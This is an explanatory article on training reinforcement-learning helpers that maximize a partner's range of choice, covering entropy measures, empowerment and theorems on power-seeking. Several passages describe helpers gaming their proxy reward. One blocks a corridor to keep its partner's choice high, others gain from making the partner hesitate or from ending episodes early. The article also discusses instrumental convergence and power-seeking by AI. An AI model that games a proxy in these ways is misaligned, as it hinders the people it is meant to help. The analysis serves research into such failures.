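# Training agents to help others by maximizing their choices

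## What a choice-maximizing helper is

A choice-maximizing helper is an agent that learns to assist another agent by widening the range of things the other can do next, without being told what the other is trying to achieve. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques developed it in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, first posted in 2021 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022.

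The simplest experiment takes place on a small grid of cells. One agent, the partner, has learned to walk to a green apple. A door blocks the way and stays open only while an agent stands on a switch elsewhere on the grid. The other agent, the helper, gets no reward when the partner eats the apple. Its only reward is an estimate of how wide a range of places the partner could reach. Opening the door lets the partner reach cells beyond its own side, so the estimate goes up. Given suitable settings, the helper learns to walk to the switch and stay there, and the partner gets the apple.

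### Markov games, policies and discounting

The formal setting for this is a Markov game, which *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought into reinforcement learning. The usual model until then, the Markov decision process, has a single learner in an environment whose rules never change. It treats any other agent as part of that environment, with fixed behavior, a view Littman called solipsistic.

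A Markov game has a set of states, each a full description of the situation, including where each agent stands, whether the door is open, and whether the apple is still there. Each agent has its own set of actions, such as moving one cell or staying put. A transition function takes the current state and one action from every agent and gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier history. Each agent also has its own reward function. The designer of a helper can't change the partner's reward function and has to decide what the helper's should be.

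A policy is an agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Probabilities matter in games such as rock, paper, scissors, where a player who always makes the same move loses to anyone who notices, and the best policy plays each move a third of the time. Littman studied contests of this kind, restricting his analysis to two players with exactly opposed goals. He conceded that this made it impossible to study cooperation, which is the helper's purpose.

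Each agent in a Markov game maximizes the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *j* steps from now is multiplied by the discount factor raised to the power *j*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. The discount factor can also be read as the chance that the game continues after each step. When Littman tested his soccer-playing agents, he imitated a discount factor of 0.9 by giving every step a one-in-ten chance of ending the game in a draw.

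One more tool is necessary. Entropy expresses, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the partner is certain to be in one cell, the entropy of its position is 0. If it is equally likely to be in any of eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. Uneven odds lower the entropy, so a partner that could end up in either of two cells, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of only 0.47 bits.

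### The helper's objective

Franzmeyer and colleagues define the best policy for the helper as the one that maximizes the discounted sum of the partner's choice. In symbols,

$$\pi_H^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_H}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_H^{\,t}\, C_P(s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi_H$ is the helper's policy, $\gamma_H$ is its discount factor, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $C_P(s_t)$ is the partner's choice in that state. The expectation averages over chance in the environment and in both agents' policies. "Choice" is a placeholder for one of three measures: the number of states the partner can be in some steps later, the entropy of that later state, or the entropy of its next action.

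This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem except for its unusual reward, so ordinary algorithms apply. On the grid, Franzmeyer and colleagues used Q-learning, which learns to estimate the total future reward that follows from taking each action in each state.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula leads the helper to the switch. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be in any of four cells while the door is shut and any of eight while it is open. By the entropy measure, its choice is 2 bits with the door shut and 3 bits with it open. With a discount factor of 0.7, a helper that stands on the switch forever collects 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10, against about 6.7 for one that never goes near it. If the switch is five steps away, the first extra bit is worth 0.17 to this helper. With a discount factor of 0.1, it would be worth 0.00001, and almost any small gain available sooner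 would outweigh it.

This roughly matches what happened in the experiment. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7 and several look-ahead horizons (how many steps ahead the helper measures the partner's choice). With a longer horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper opened the door. With a short horizon and the lower factor, it did nothing coordinated and the partner got no help.

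### What the helper is given

The helper sees what the partner does and the state of the world, which on the grid means both agents' positions, the door and the apple. It keeps a running count of how often one state follows another, and it estimates how much choice the partner has from these counts. It never receives the partner's reward, and nobody tells it where the goal is.

The partner's goal affects the helper's data, because the partner walks toward its apple and the helper learns where the partner might be in a few steps by watching it walk. But the helper never works out what the partner's goal is and gets no reward when the partner reaches it.

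In two larger experiments, a foraging game and a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the helper's reward directly from the partner's policy instead of estimating it, so that estimation errors would not affect the comparison. In the foraging game, that policy came from the partner's Q-values, its learned forecasts of its own reward. The policy's entropy reflects how evenly the partner rates its actions but not which one it rates highest, so using it does not reveal the partner's goal to the helper. Still, a helper outside the laboratory would have to learn the partner's policy from observation, and these two experiments do not show how much worse it would do.

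The partner in the main experiments had also stopped learning, because the researchers trained it first and then froze its policy. From the helper's side, this turns the Markov game back into the one-learner problem that Littman wanted to move beyond. The researchers repeated the grid experiments with both agents learning from scratch at the same time and got the same outcomes, which is some reassurance, but only for small grid environments.

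More familiar kinds of helper need more information. A reward-sharing helper trains on the partner's own reward, so it is rewarded whenever the partner eats the apple. On the door grid it always succeeds. But someone has to specify the partner's reward, which is easy in a game and hard for a person, whose preferences may be vague or contradictory. A goal-inferring helper guesses the partner's goal from their actions. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tests one as a comparison for its own method. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for them to move, and the helper could move the blocks. The helper kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every move the person made. With two candidates, one of them right, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from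 the list, and to 50% when every cell on the grid was a candidate. In the failures, the helper put a block on the true goal and the person waited next to it, which gave the helper no new evidence, so the trial stalled. A helper that kept no list of goals and instead increased the person's control over the grid succeeded every time, but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for the inferring helper with the correct two-goal list.

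### Where the idea came from

The idea of a choice-maximizing helper grew out of a measure of how well placed an agent is to act on its own behalf. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted something more general than utility functions, because designers have to write and adjust a new one for every system and task. They found hints of it in the board game Othello, where strategy advanced once players realized that having more legal moves is, other things equal, an advantage. Money similarly gives a person more options, and sugar does the same for a bacterium. Their measure, empowerment, is how much an agent's own actions determine what it later senses. They had survival and evolution in mind, and the paper doesn't discuss helping other agents.

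Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used empowerment to make video game companions help the player. Such companions mostly run on fixed scripts and behave foolishly when the game world changes around them. Theirs picks the action that maximizes a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), the companion's influence over what the player senses (0.3), and the companion's own empowerment (0.2). A dead player has no empowerment, so when an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion favoured positions from which it could fire at the enemy or take the bullet itself. They found the weights by experimenting, and their evidence was qualitative, from scenes they designed for the purpose.

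In 2020, Du and colleagues tested this approach with real people. They added a term for the person's empowerment to the helper's reward, using an approximation because the real quantity takes too long to compute during play. Twenty participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot's help. They succeeded 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included this term and 17% of the time when it did not.

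Franzmeyer and colleagues objected that this method is not fully unsupervised and needs a simulator of the environment to produce its estimates. Their helper measures the range of states open to the partner, which it can learn by watching.

Much of the later work has gone back to empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains a helper whose reward comes from learned representations of states and actions, which is another way to avoid needing a simulator. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models, with an assistant that learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander to the grid, and the assistant knows neither the bystander's goal nor that of the person it serves.

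### In what sense it is altruistic

Franzmeyer and colleagues call their helper altruistic in a loose everyday sense, meaning that its behaviour is intended to benefit another, sometimes to the actor's detriment. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012) complained in *Altruism across disciplines* that researchers use the word for four different things. For many psychologists and philosophers, an altruistic act is motivated only by a wish to improve others' welfare. For evolutionary biologists, altruism is behaviour that helps others survive and reproduce while permanently reducing the actor's own prospects, as when honeybee workers spend their lives rearing the queen's offspring. Experimental economists sometimes mean costly behaviour with no foreseeable payback, and sometimes a preference for helping at one's own expense.

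None of these senses of "altruistic" fits the helper very well. The biologists' sense and both of the economists' senses require the altruist to give something up, and an agent whose entire reward is the partner's choice gives up nothing by standing on a switch. The game companion of 2016 comes closer, since part of its weighting went to its own empowerment and it could in principle have to trade some of that away. The psychologists' sense depends on motive, and the only clear intention here belongs to the researchers who chose the reward. "Helpful" would have described the agent just as well as "altruistic" and implied less.

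Franzmeyer and colleagues judge whether the helper is helpful by the partner's reward, never by the helper's own. On the door grid, they test whether the partner gets the apple. In the foraging game, they measure the reward the partner collects from apples that two agents must approach together, and in tag, they measure how often the chasers catch the partner. They also ran a test without movement, in which the helper hands out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes, and they measured how often a consumer tries to use a resource and fails. Keeping the score separate from the training signal matters because a helper can raise its partner's estimated choice without helping it. On another layout of the same grid, with a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper stood at the entrance to the corridor that led to the apple. This kept the partner in the open, where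 its estimated choice was higher, and away from the apple.

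## Deciding whether more options can stand in for an unknown goal

A designer can measure and reward a partner's range of choice as a proxy for whether the partner gets what it wants. A helper that blocks a corridor to keep its partner's choice high increases the proxy but hinders the partner. Better settings might fix this, but only if having more options usually helps the partner reach its goal.

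### Why options are a good guess

Money and freedom of movement help with most plans, even when the goals are very different. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In Nick Bostrom's standard 2012 formulation, some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that these are two separate claims. Money may be useful for many goals even if not everyone with those goals would do anything to get it. He writes that money would further many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

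Thorstad criticizes the fear that AI systems will seize power, which depends on the claim that agents will pursue power. A helper needs only the weaker claim that having more options is useful, because its partner can benefit from them even if it would never seek them out itself. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supports this weaker claim with a general model of decisions, in which power is useful for many goals under several formal definitions, though to different degrees.

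Keeping options open is among the most general of these shared steps, and it suits a helper because it divides the work sensibly. The partner knows its goal and the helper doesn't, so the helper leaves as much as possible available and the partner picks. Suppose *F* is the set of futures open to the partner, where each future *f* lists how much time the partner will spend in each state, and *r* lists the partner's reward in each state. An optimal partner takes the future with the highest total reward. If the helper adds futures to *F* and removes none, the result is a larger set *F′*, and

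$$\max_{f \in F'} f \cdot r \;\ge\; \max_{f \in F} f \cdot r \quad \text{for every } r.$$

On the door grid, opening the door adds the cells on the far side to those the partner can reach and takes none away, so it can't make an optimal partner worse off. This holds for every goal, including goals that nobody thought of. A helper that infers the goal doesn't have this guarantee, because the true goal may be missing from its list of candidates.

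Franzmeyer and colleagues hypothesize that, in general, a partner that rationally pursues its goals will pursue them better when it has more choices. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses much the same reasoning for its writing assistant, which should help the most people by taking actions that lead them to states with many choices. For mathematical support, Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a theorem about agents that act for themselves.

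### What the theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal behavior looks like when the goal is unknown. They fixed an environment's states, actions and rules and let the reward function vary. The agent's options in a state are its visit distributions. Each one lists how often the agent will be in each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward in its state.

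Suppose the agent must choose between actions *a* and *b*. The theorem requires the options after *a* to "contain a copy" of the options after *b*. This means that one relabeling of the states, which swaps some of them in pairs, turns every visit distribution available after *b* into one available after *a*. Having more states to visit isn't enough. If *b* leads straight to three rooms and *a* leads to a hundred rooms at the end of a long road, the options after *a* don't contain a copy of those after *b*, because none of them puts the agent in a room by the next step. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach the states behind each action only by choosing that action now.

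In a small example from Turner and colleagues, going left leads to a pair of states that the agent can move between, but it can stay put in only one of them. Going right leads to a similar pair where it can stay put in either. If the left states are swapped for the right ones, everything the agent can do on the left becomes something it can do on the right, so the condition holds. Going right is therefore optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor.

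"Most" has an unusual meaning here. Take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. The resulting collection is the orbit of that reward function. For every orbit,

$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : \text{only } a \text{ is optimal}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : \text{only } b \text{ is optimal}\}$$

where "only *a* is optimal" compares *a* with *b* alone. Turner and colleagues liken this to a vote among the shuffled versions, which *a* can't lose. The proof works by pairing voters. Whenever some reward function makes *b* strictly better than *a*, the swap that carries *b*'s options into *a*'s turns it into another reward function that makes *a* strictly better than *b*. Each vote for *b* therefore has its own opposing vote for *a*. A reward for staying in the left-hand resting place, for instance, pairs off with an equal reward for staying in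 the matching place on the right.

The vote gives each shuffled version equal weight. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, and note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, not an arbitrary one.

A companion theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. For most reward functions, such agents end up in the part of the environment with more places to settle. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that walks into a ghost can settle only on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

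### From an agent's own options to someone else's

In both theorems the agent that acts also has the goal and enjoys the options. A helper acts on someone else's options, so neither theorem applies to it directly. But Turner and colleagues also proved something about states, which comes closer. They define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could expect from there on, averaged over possible reward functions:

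$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here γ is the agent's discount factor and *V\** is the highest total reward it can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for being in *s* because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3. When one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most distributions of reward functions, in the same voting sense.

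This result holds no matter who put the agent in the state. If a helper can bring its partner to either of two states, and the options in one include a copy of the options in the other, the state with more options is better when the helper knows nothing else about its partner. But the result compares averages over many possible goals, so that state may be worse for the partner's actual goal.

The helper's measure also differs from what Turner and colleagues compare. Discrete choice counts the states that the partner can be in after some number of steps, and a higher count doesn't guarantee that one set of options contains a copy of the other. Franzmeyer and colleagues summarize the theorem in terms of reaching more states, which is a looser condition. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* goes further. It takes the theorem to suggest that most reward functions reward maximizing future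 choices, and it doesn't mention similarity.

Counting reachable destinations can mislead if the count ignores travel time, even when one set of destinations contains the other. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which going north leads to a state with three resting places, and going northeast leads to a state with two of the same three. The northern state has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. Yet with random rewards, going north is optimal only a third of the time, when the extra resting place is the best one. In the other two-thirds of cases, a helper that counted resting places would send its partner on a detour. The guarantee that extra options never hurt applies only when the options are whole futures, including their delays.

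Using more options as a stand-in for the partner's goal also assumes that the partner is alone. Opening a door for the partner may also open it for a pursuer, and then the partner can no longer choose among the extra futures.

The closest thing to a theorem about helping itself is in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, though it concerns empowerment and not range of choice. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

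$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted sum of the partner's empowerment, $\mathcal{J}$ is the partner's reward averaged over possible goals, and β measures how reliably the partner picks its better actions. Raising empowerment thus raises a floor under the average reward. The proof assumes that the partner's reward function is drawn uniformly, so that no state is likelier than another to be valuable, and that every state is reachable. Those are strong assumptions, and the conclusion is still modest. The partner's reward may already be well above the floor, in which case raising the floor needn't change it. And a helper can raise an average over goals while making things worse for the partner in front of it. Nobody appears to have proved an equivalent result for range of choice.

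### Two doors

Suppose a partner stands in a hall with two closed doors. One leads to four rooms and the other to a single room. The partner wants to get to one of the five rooms, and the helper can open only one door. A helper that counts options always opens the door to the four rooms. How often this works depends on where the goal is likely to be:

| Chance that the goal is in the single room | Helper that counts options | Helper that knows only the odds | Helper that knows the goal |
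|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (all five rooms equally likely) | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

If all the rooms are equally likely to hold the goal, choosing the side with more rooms is the best the helper can do without learning more about the partner. This rule succeeds only when the goal is on that side, so it does worse than a coin toss if the goal is more than 50% likely to be in the single room, such as when it is there nine times out of ten.

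Turner and colleagues' condition holds in all three rows, because swapping the single room with any one of the four turns the smaller set of options into part of the larger one, and their conclusion holds too. Shuffling the odds among the rooms in the 90% case gives five versions, each with a different room as the 90% favorite, and four of the five favor the larger door. The helper can fail nine times out of ten while the theorem remains true, because the actual partner's odds are the one version that favors the door to the single room.

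The example also shows that a larger set of options is not always a superset of a smaller one. If the helper could open both doors, the partner could reach every room, so opening both would be right for any goal. If the helper can open only one, opening the door to the four rooms leaves the single room closed. A partner that wanted the single room is no worse off than if both doors had stayed shut, but it misses the help it could have had. Now suppose that the door to the single room starts open, and that opening the other door closes it. A helper that counts rooms would still open the door to the four rooms, shutting the one the partner was about to use. The partner would have been better off without a helper.

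Partners who value every room at least a little lose less when the helper doesn't know their goal. Suppose that the partner's reward for each room is a random number between 0 and 1 and that it goes to the best room it can reach. Behind the larger door, it gets 0.80 on average, compared with 0.83 if the helper knew all five rewards. Not knowing the goal causes large losses mainly when the partner values one outcome highly and the others not at all.

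Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives no guarantee for any one optimal policy, and that objectives like theirs "do not yet come with strict guarantees of optimizing for other agents' rewards".

### When the proxy is reasonable

More options help a partner only if it can use them. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the partner rationally pursues its goals. The proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a Boltzmann-rational partner, which is more likely to pick better actions but sometimes picks worse ones. Turner and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with a more limited agent. One state has an astronomical number of actions, but all except two lead to the same place, so it offers three destinations. A neighboring state offers two that are easy to find. Their formula assigns more power to the first state, but an agent that learns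 by trial and error will almost certainly never discover two of its three destinations and would do better in the neighboring state. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal to learned policies. For a particular partner, it is more informative to add an option in a trial run and see whether the partner ever takes it.

The helper should also count only states that the partner might care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe an assistant that can give a person either a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person wants, or controls that let the person reach any of their four possible goals. If the person flips one switch or none at each of three steps, the board allows 512 histories.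 The useful controls allow 13, because the person can reach one of four goals at any of three steps, or none. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore hands over the board, and the person can't reach any goal.

A helper that learns from the partner's behavior partly avoids this mistake, because switches the partner ignores add nothing to the count. But a Boltzmann-rational partner that can't reach any goal has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it would press switches at random and its measured choice would be high.

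Useless options account for only part of the gap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no outcome was useless. They ranked the states by empowerment and by how attainable the goals were. The rank correlation was 0.58, so the two rankings put a pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time.

The number of reachable states also depends on how the designer describes the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If the state description records every particle, a helper that leaves the room dusty can multiply the states its partner can reach. Before training, a designer can list what the partner might plausibly want and check that the extra states differ in ways that matter to those goals.

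The last thing to check is how much is already known about the goal. If the goal is more likely to lie on the side with fewer options, counting options favors the wrong side, and a helper will do better by acting on those odds. Counting options also misleads a helper when the goal itself reduces the partner's later options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. A helper that rewarded itself for the family's range of destinations would have a reason to interfere with that decision.

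## Choosing a measure of the partner's options

A designer who accepts options as a stand-in for a goal still needs a number for the helper to maximize. The simplest is a count of choices, as in a maxim by the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, quoted in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014): "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". The maxim is about the actor's own choices, but Franzmeyer and colleagues apply the idea to another agent's. They start with a plain count and then replace it with two measures that are easier to compute.

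### Counting states

Discrete choice is the number of states the partner can be in after *n* steps:

$$\mathrm{DC}^n(s_t) = \left|\{\, s : P(S_{t+n}=s \mid s_t) > 0 \,\}\right|$$

Here $s_t$ is the present state, $S_{t+n}$ is the state *n* steps later, and *P* is the probability of that later state given how the environment works and how the agents behave. Every state with a probability above zero adds one to the count, however small the probability.

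If a partner on an open grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, its discrete choice is 5 at a horizon of one step, 13 at two steps and 25 at three. At the closed end of a corridor one cell wide, it is 2, 3 and 4. A longer horizon separates open ground from dead ends more sharply, and it also lets distant doors affect the count. The formula counts the cells the partner can occupy after exactly *n* steps, which matters if the partner never stands still. After two moves, such a partner can be in only 9 of the 13 cells, because an even number of moves can't take it to a neighboring cell.

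A helper can estimate these numbers by counting which state follows which. It turns the counts into one-step probabilities and combines them to estimate probabilities several steps ahead. If it has seen the partner go from A to B and, at another time, from B to C, it can work out that C is possible two steps after A without having seen the whole path.

This method handles rare states poorly. If the partner moves to a certain cell 1% of the time, a helper that has watched 50 moves has only about a 40% chance of having seen it go there. The cell counts in full as soon as the helper sees this once, so a single accident or sensor error can change the helper's reward as much as a newly opened door. In a large environment, the helper may never see most of the states, and if position can take any value, the count is usually infinite.

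### From counts to entropy

Entropic choice is the entropy of the same future state:

$$\mathrm{EC}^n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t) = -\sum_s P(S_{t+n}=s\mid s_t)\,\log_2 P(S_{t+n}=s\mid s_t)$$

With entropy as the measure, a state that the partner almost never enters adds almost nothing. Galvin (2014), in *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting*, suggests thinking of entropy as average surprise. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and a certain event has none.

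Entropic choice can never be larger than the logarithm of discrete choice. The proof takes one line. Suppose a random variable *X* can take *k* values with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, all above zero. Then

$$H(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}\;\le\;\log_2\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\cdot\frac{1}{p_i}\right)=\log_2 k$$

The middle inequality is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm's curve bends downward, so an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Inside the brackets, each probability times its reciprocal is 1, so the *k* terms add up to *k*. The two sides are equal only when all *k* values are equally likely, as *Alternative Entropy Bounds for Perfect Matchings in Bipartite Graphs* (2026) states in its preliminaries.

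Discrete choice and entropic choice can differ widely. If a partner can reach four cells with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, its discrete choice is 4, or 2 bits on the logarithmic scale. Its entropic choice is only about 0.24 bits, the entropy of an even choice among about 1.2 cells. The likely cell contributes 0.04 bits. The three rare cells together contribute 0.20 bits, because each has a surprise of 6.64 bits but is reached only 1% of the time.

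Entropic choice, in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of discrete choice, so a helper that raises its partner's entropic choice to 2 bits guarantees it at least four possible states. Four possible states don't guarantee 2 bits, however, and the two measures can rank situations differently. A partner that goes left or right with equal odds has a discrete choice of 2 and an entropic choice of 1 bit. If the partner could instead reach four cells, but with odds so uneven that its entropic choice was below 1 bit, a helper that counts states would prefer the four cells and a helper that uses entropy would prefer the two.

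Entropic choice is also easier to estimate from limited data. If the helper misses one of the three rare cells, it will count 3 cells instead of 4, but its entropy estimate will fall only from 0.24 to about 0.16 bits.

For continuous positions, differential entropy replaces the sum in entropy with an integral, but the bound above no longer holds. *C-STEP* (2026), which concerns safe navigation for mobile agents, uses the formula for a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, which is $\ln(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e})$. With ε = 0.1, this gives about −1.27 bits, although the number of possible positions is infinite. Comparisons between states still work, because a change of units adds the same amount everywhere. But if the reward is negative at every step, a helper that can end the game early has a reason to do so.

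### Why the partner's habits matter

Entropic choice depends on the partner's habits as well as on the environment. In the four-cell example, a partner that wanders evenly among the cells has an entropic choice of 2 bits. A partner that strongly prefers one cell has 0.24 bits, even though the environment is the same.

The entropy can therefore be low for two reasons. The partner may rarely visit the three cells because it doesn't want to go there, in which case it has lost nothing. Or the cells may be hard to reach, for instance because a door jams 99 times out of 100, and a helper could usefully fix the door. The entropy is the same in both cases, so a designer who wants to tell them apart needs other evidence, such as what the partner does when the cells are easy to reach.

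A partner's entropic choice also falls as it learns, because it tries many different actions at first but walks directly to its apple once it knows the way. A helper rewarded for entropic choice would gain from anything that made the partner hesitate, such as a box placed so that two routes become equally long.

Discrete choice is less sensitive to the partner's habits but still depends on them, because it counts only states the partner sometimes reaches. If the partner always takes the same action in the same state, the environment is deterministic, and the helper's behavior is fixed, then discrete choice is 1 and entropic choice is 0 in every state, however many doors are open. Neither measure would then give the helper a reason to open another door, so the method needs some randomness in the partner's behavior.

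One way to keep the partner's habits from affecting the measure is to imagine a partner that moves at random and count the states it could reach. The result depends only on the environment, but it gives full weight to places the real partner would never visit. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's own actions determine its future, also avoids depending on habits. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, its strict definition takes the maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

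High entropic choice also doesn't mean that the partner explores widely. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that stays in a small area with many states it can switch between. Its next state is hard to predict at every step, but even over a long period it sees very little of its environment. A helper could therefore earn a high reward while its partner paces around one well-connected hall all day.

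### Immediate choice

Both measures so far require a forecast of where the partner will be. Immediate choice drops the forecast and uses the entropy of the partner's next action:

$$\mathrm{IC}(s_t) = H(A_t\mid s_t) = -\sum_a \pi_P(a\mid s_t)\,\log_2 \pi_P(a\mid s_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the partner's action and $\pi_P$ is its policy. The helper needs only the probability of each partner action in the current state. It doesn't need a model of the environment, and the calculation is a single short sum.

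Franzmeyer and colleagues derive this formula from entropic choice by assuming that looking one step ahead is enough. They also assume that no two actions lead to the same state, so the variety of next actions equals the variety of next states. They think this second assumption often holds in navigation, where steps in different directions lead to different places.

The exact relation shows what the second assumption leaves out. Galvin proves the chain rule, by which the entropy of two things together equals the entropy of one plus the entropy that remains in the other once the first is known. Applying it to the action and the next state in both orders gives

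$$H(S_{t+1}\mid s_t) = H(A_t\mid s_t) + H(S_{t+1}\mid A_t, s_t) - H(A_t\mid S_{t+1}, s_t)$$

The left side is one-step entropic choice, and the first term on the right is immediate choice. The last term is the uncertainty about which action the partner took once its new state is known, which is zero if different actions always lead to different states. The middle term is the uncertainty about where an action will lead. It is zero only if the environment is deterministic, so the shortcut also requires that.

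Walls alone break the second assumption. A partner at the closed end of a corridor has five actions, but four of them leave it where it was, because three push against a wall and the fourth is staying put. If it picks evenly among the five, its immediate choice is 2.32 bits, the same as in an open field. The entropy of its next position is only 0.72 bits, because four times out of five it doesn't move. The same error occurs wherever several actions do the same thing, as with two buttons that call the same elevator.

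In continuous environments, the assumption can hold and still mislead. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) notes that in a simulation without randomness, different actions usually lead to different successor states, in which case empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Even a robot wedged in a corner can move very slightly in each direction, and each resulting position counts as a different state. The paper therefore adds a little random noise to the results of actions, so that differences smaller than the noise no longer count. Immediate choice has no such correction because it doesn't take the resulting positions into account.

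The first assumption, that one step is enough, fails when the important limits on the partner's options are further away. A partner in the middle of a locked room can step in every direction, just like a partner in an open field, so a one-step measure gives the helper no reason to open the door. The helper's discount factor can partly make up for this, because the helper adds up the partner's choice over many future steps, including those when the partner would be standing in the open doorway.

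The policy of a partner that plans ahead also reflects distant things, which can raise or lower the helper's reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational partner with two equally valuable actions has an immediate choice of 1 bit. Suppose the helper opens a door to the partner's goal, making one action worth 3 points more than the other. On a standard setting, the partner then takes that action 95% of the time, and its immediate choice drops to 0.28 bits. The helper therefore loses reward for doing what the partner needed.

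For such a partner, the measure also depends on the scale of the partner's rewards. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the partner's immediate choice is 0.84 bits on the same setting. Doubling both rewards leaves its preferences unchanged but makes it choose the better action more often, so its immediate choice drops to 0.53 bits. A designer can compare one partner's immediate choice across situations, but a difference between two partners may reflect only the units of their rewards.

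### Removing the helper's own movements

The state of a two-agent environment includes both agents. If a designer applies the entropy formula to this joint state, the helper earns reward for moving unpredictably, even when that does nothing for the partner. For example, if the partner is stuck in one cell and the helper steps at random to one of four cells, the joint state has 2 bits of entropy, all from the helper.

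Franzmeyer and colleagues correct this by conditioning on the helper's actions over the same *n* steps, which means measuring how uncertain the future state remains once those actions are known:

$$\mathrm{EC}^n(s_t) = H\!\left(S_{t+n}\mid A_H^{t:t+n-1}, s_t\right)$$

The symbol $A_H^{t:t+n-1}$ stands for the helper's sequence of actions from now until step *n*. By the chain rule, the same quantity is a difference between two entropies:

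$$\mathrm{EC}^n(s_t) = H\!\left(S_{t+n}, A_H^{t:t+n-1}\mid s_t\right) - H\!\left(A_H^{t:t+n-1}\mid s_t\right)$$

The first term is the joint entropy of the future state and the helper's actions, and the second is the entropy of the helper's actions alone. In the example, the four actions lead to four different cells, so the joint entropy and the action entropy are both 2 bits, and the partner's choice is 0. If the partner could also step to either of two cells with equal probability, the joint entropy would be 3 bits and the partner's choice would be 1 bit.

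The first term has to include the helper's actions as well as the state. Suppose the helper takes two steps along a line, each left or right with equal probability, while the partner stands still. There are four possible action sequences but only three final positions, because left-right and right-left both return to the start. The helper's final position has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and its actions have an entropy of 2 bits. Subtracting the entropy of the actions from that of the position would give −0.5 bits for the partner's choice. The joint entropy of state and actions is 2 bits, so subtracting the entropy of the actions from it gives the correct value of 0.

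If the helper can push the partner, it is not enough to measure the entropy of the partner's position and ignore the rest of the state, though that might seem simpler. Suppose the helper shoves its partner left or right on a coin toss. The partner's position then has an entropy of 1 bit, even though the partner decided nothing. Once the helper's actions are known, the partner's position is certain, so its choice is correctly measured as 0.

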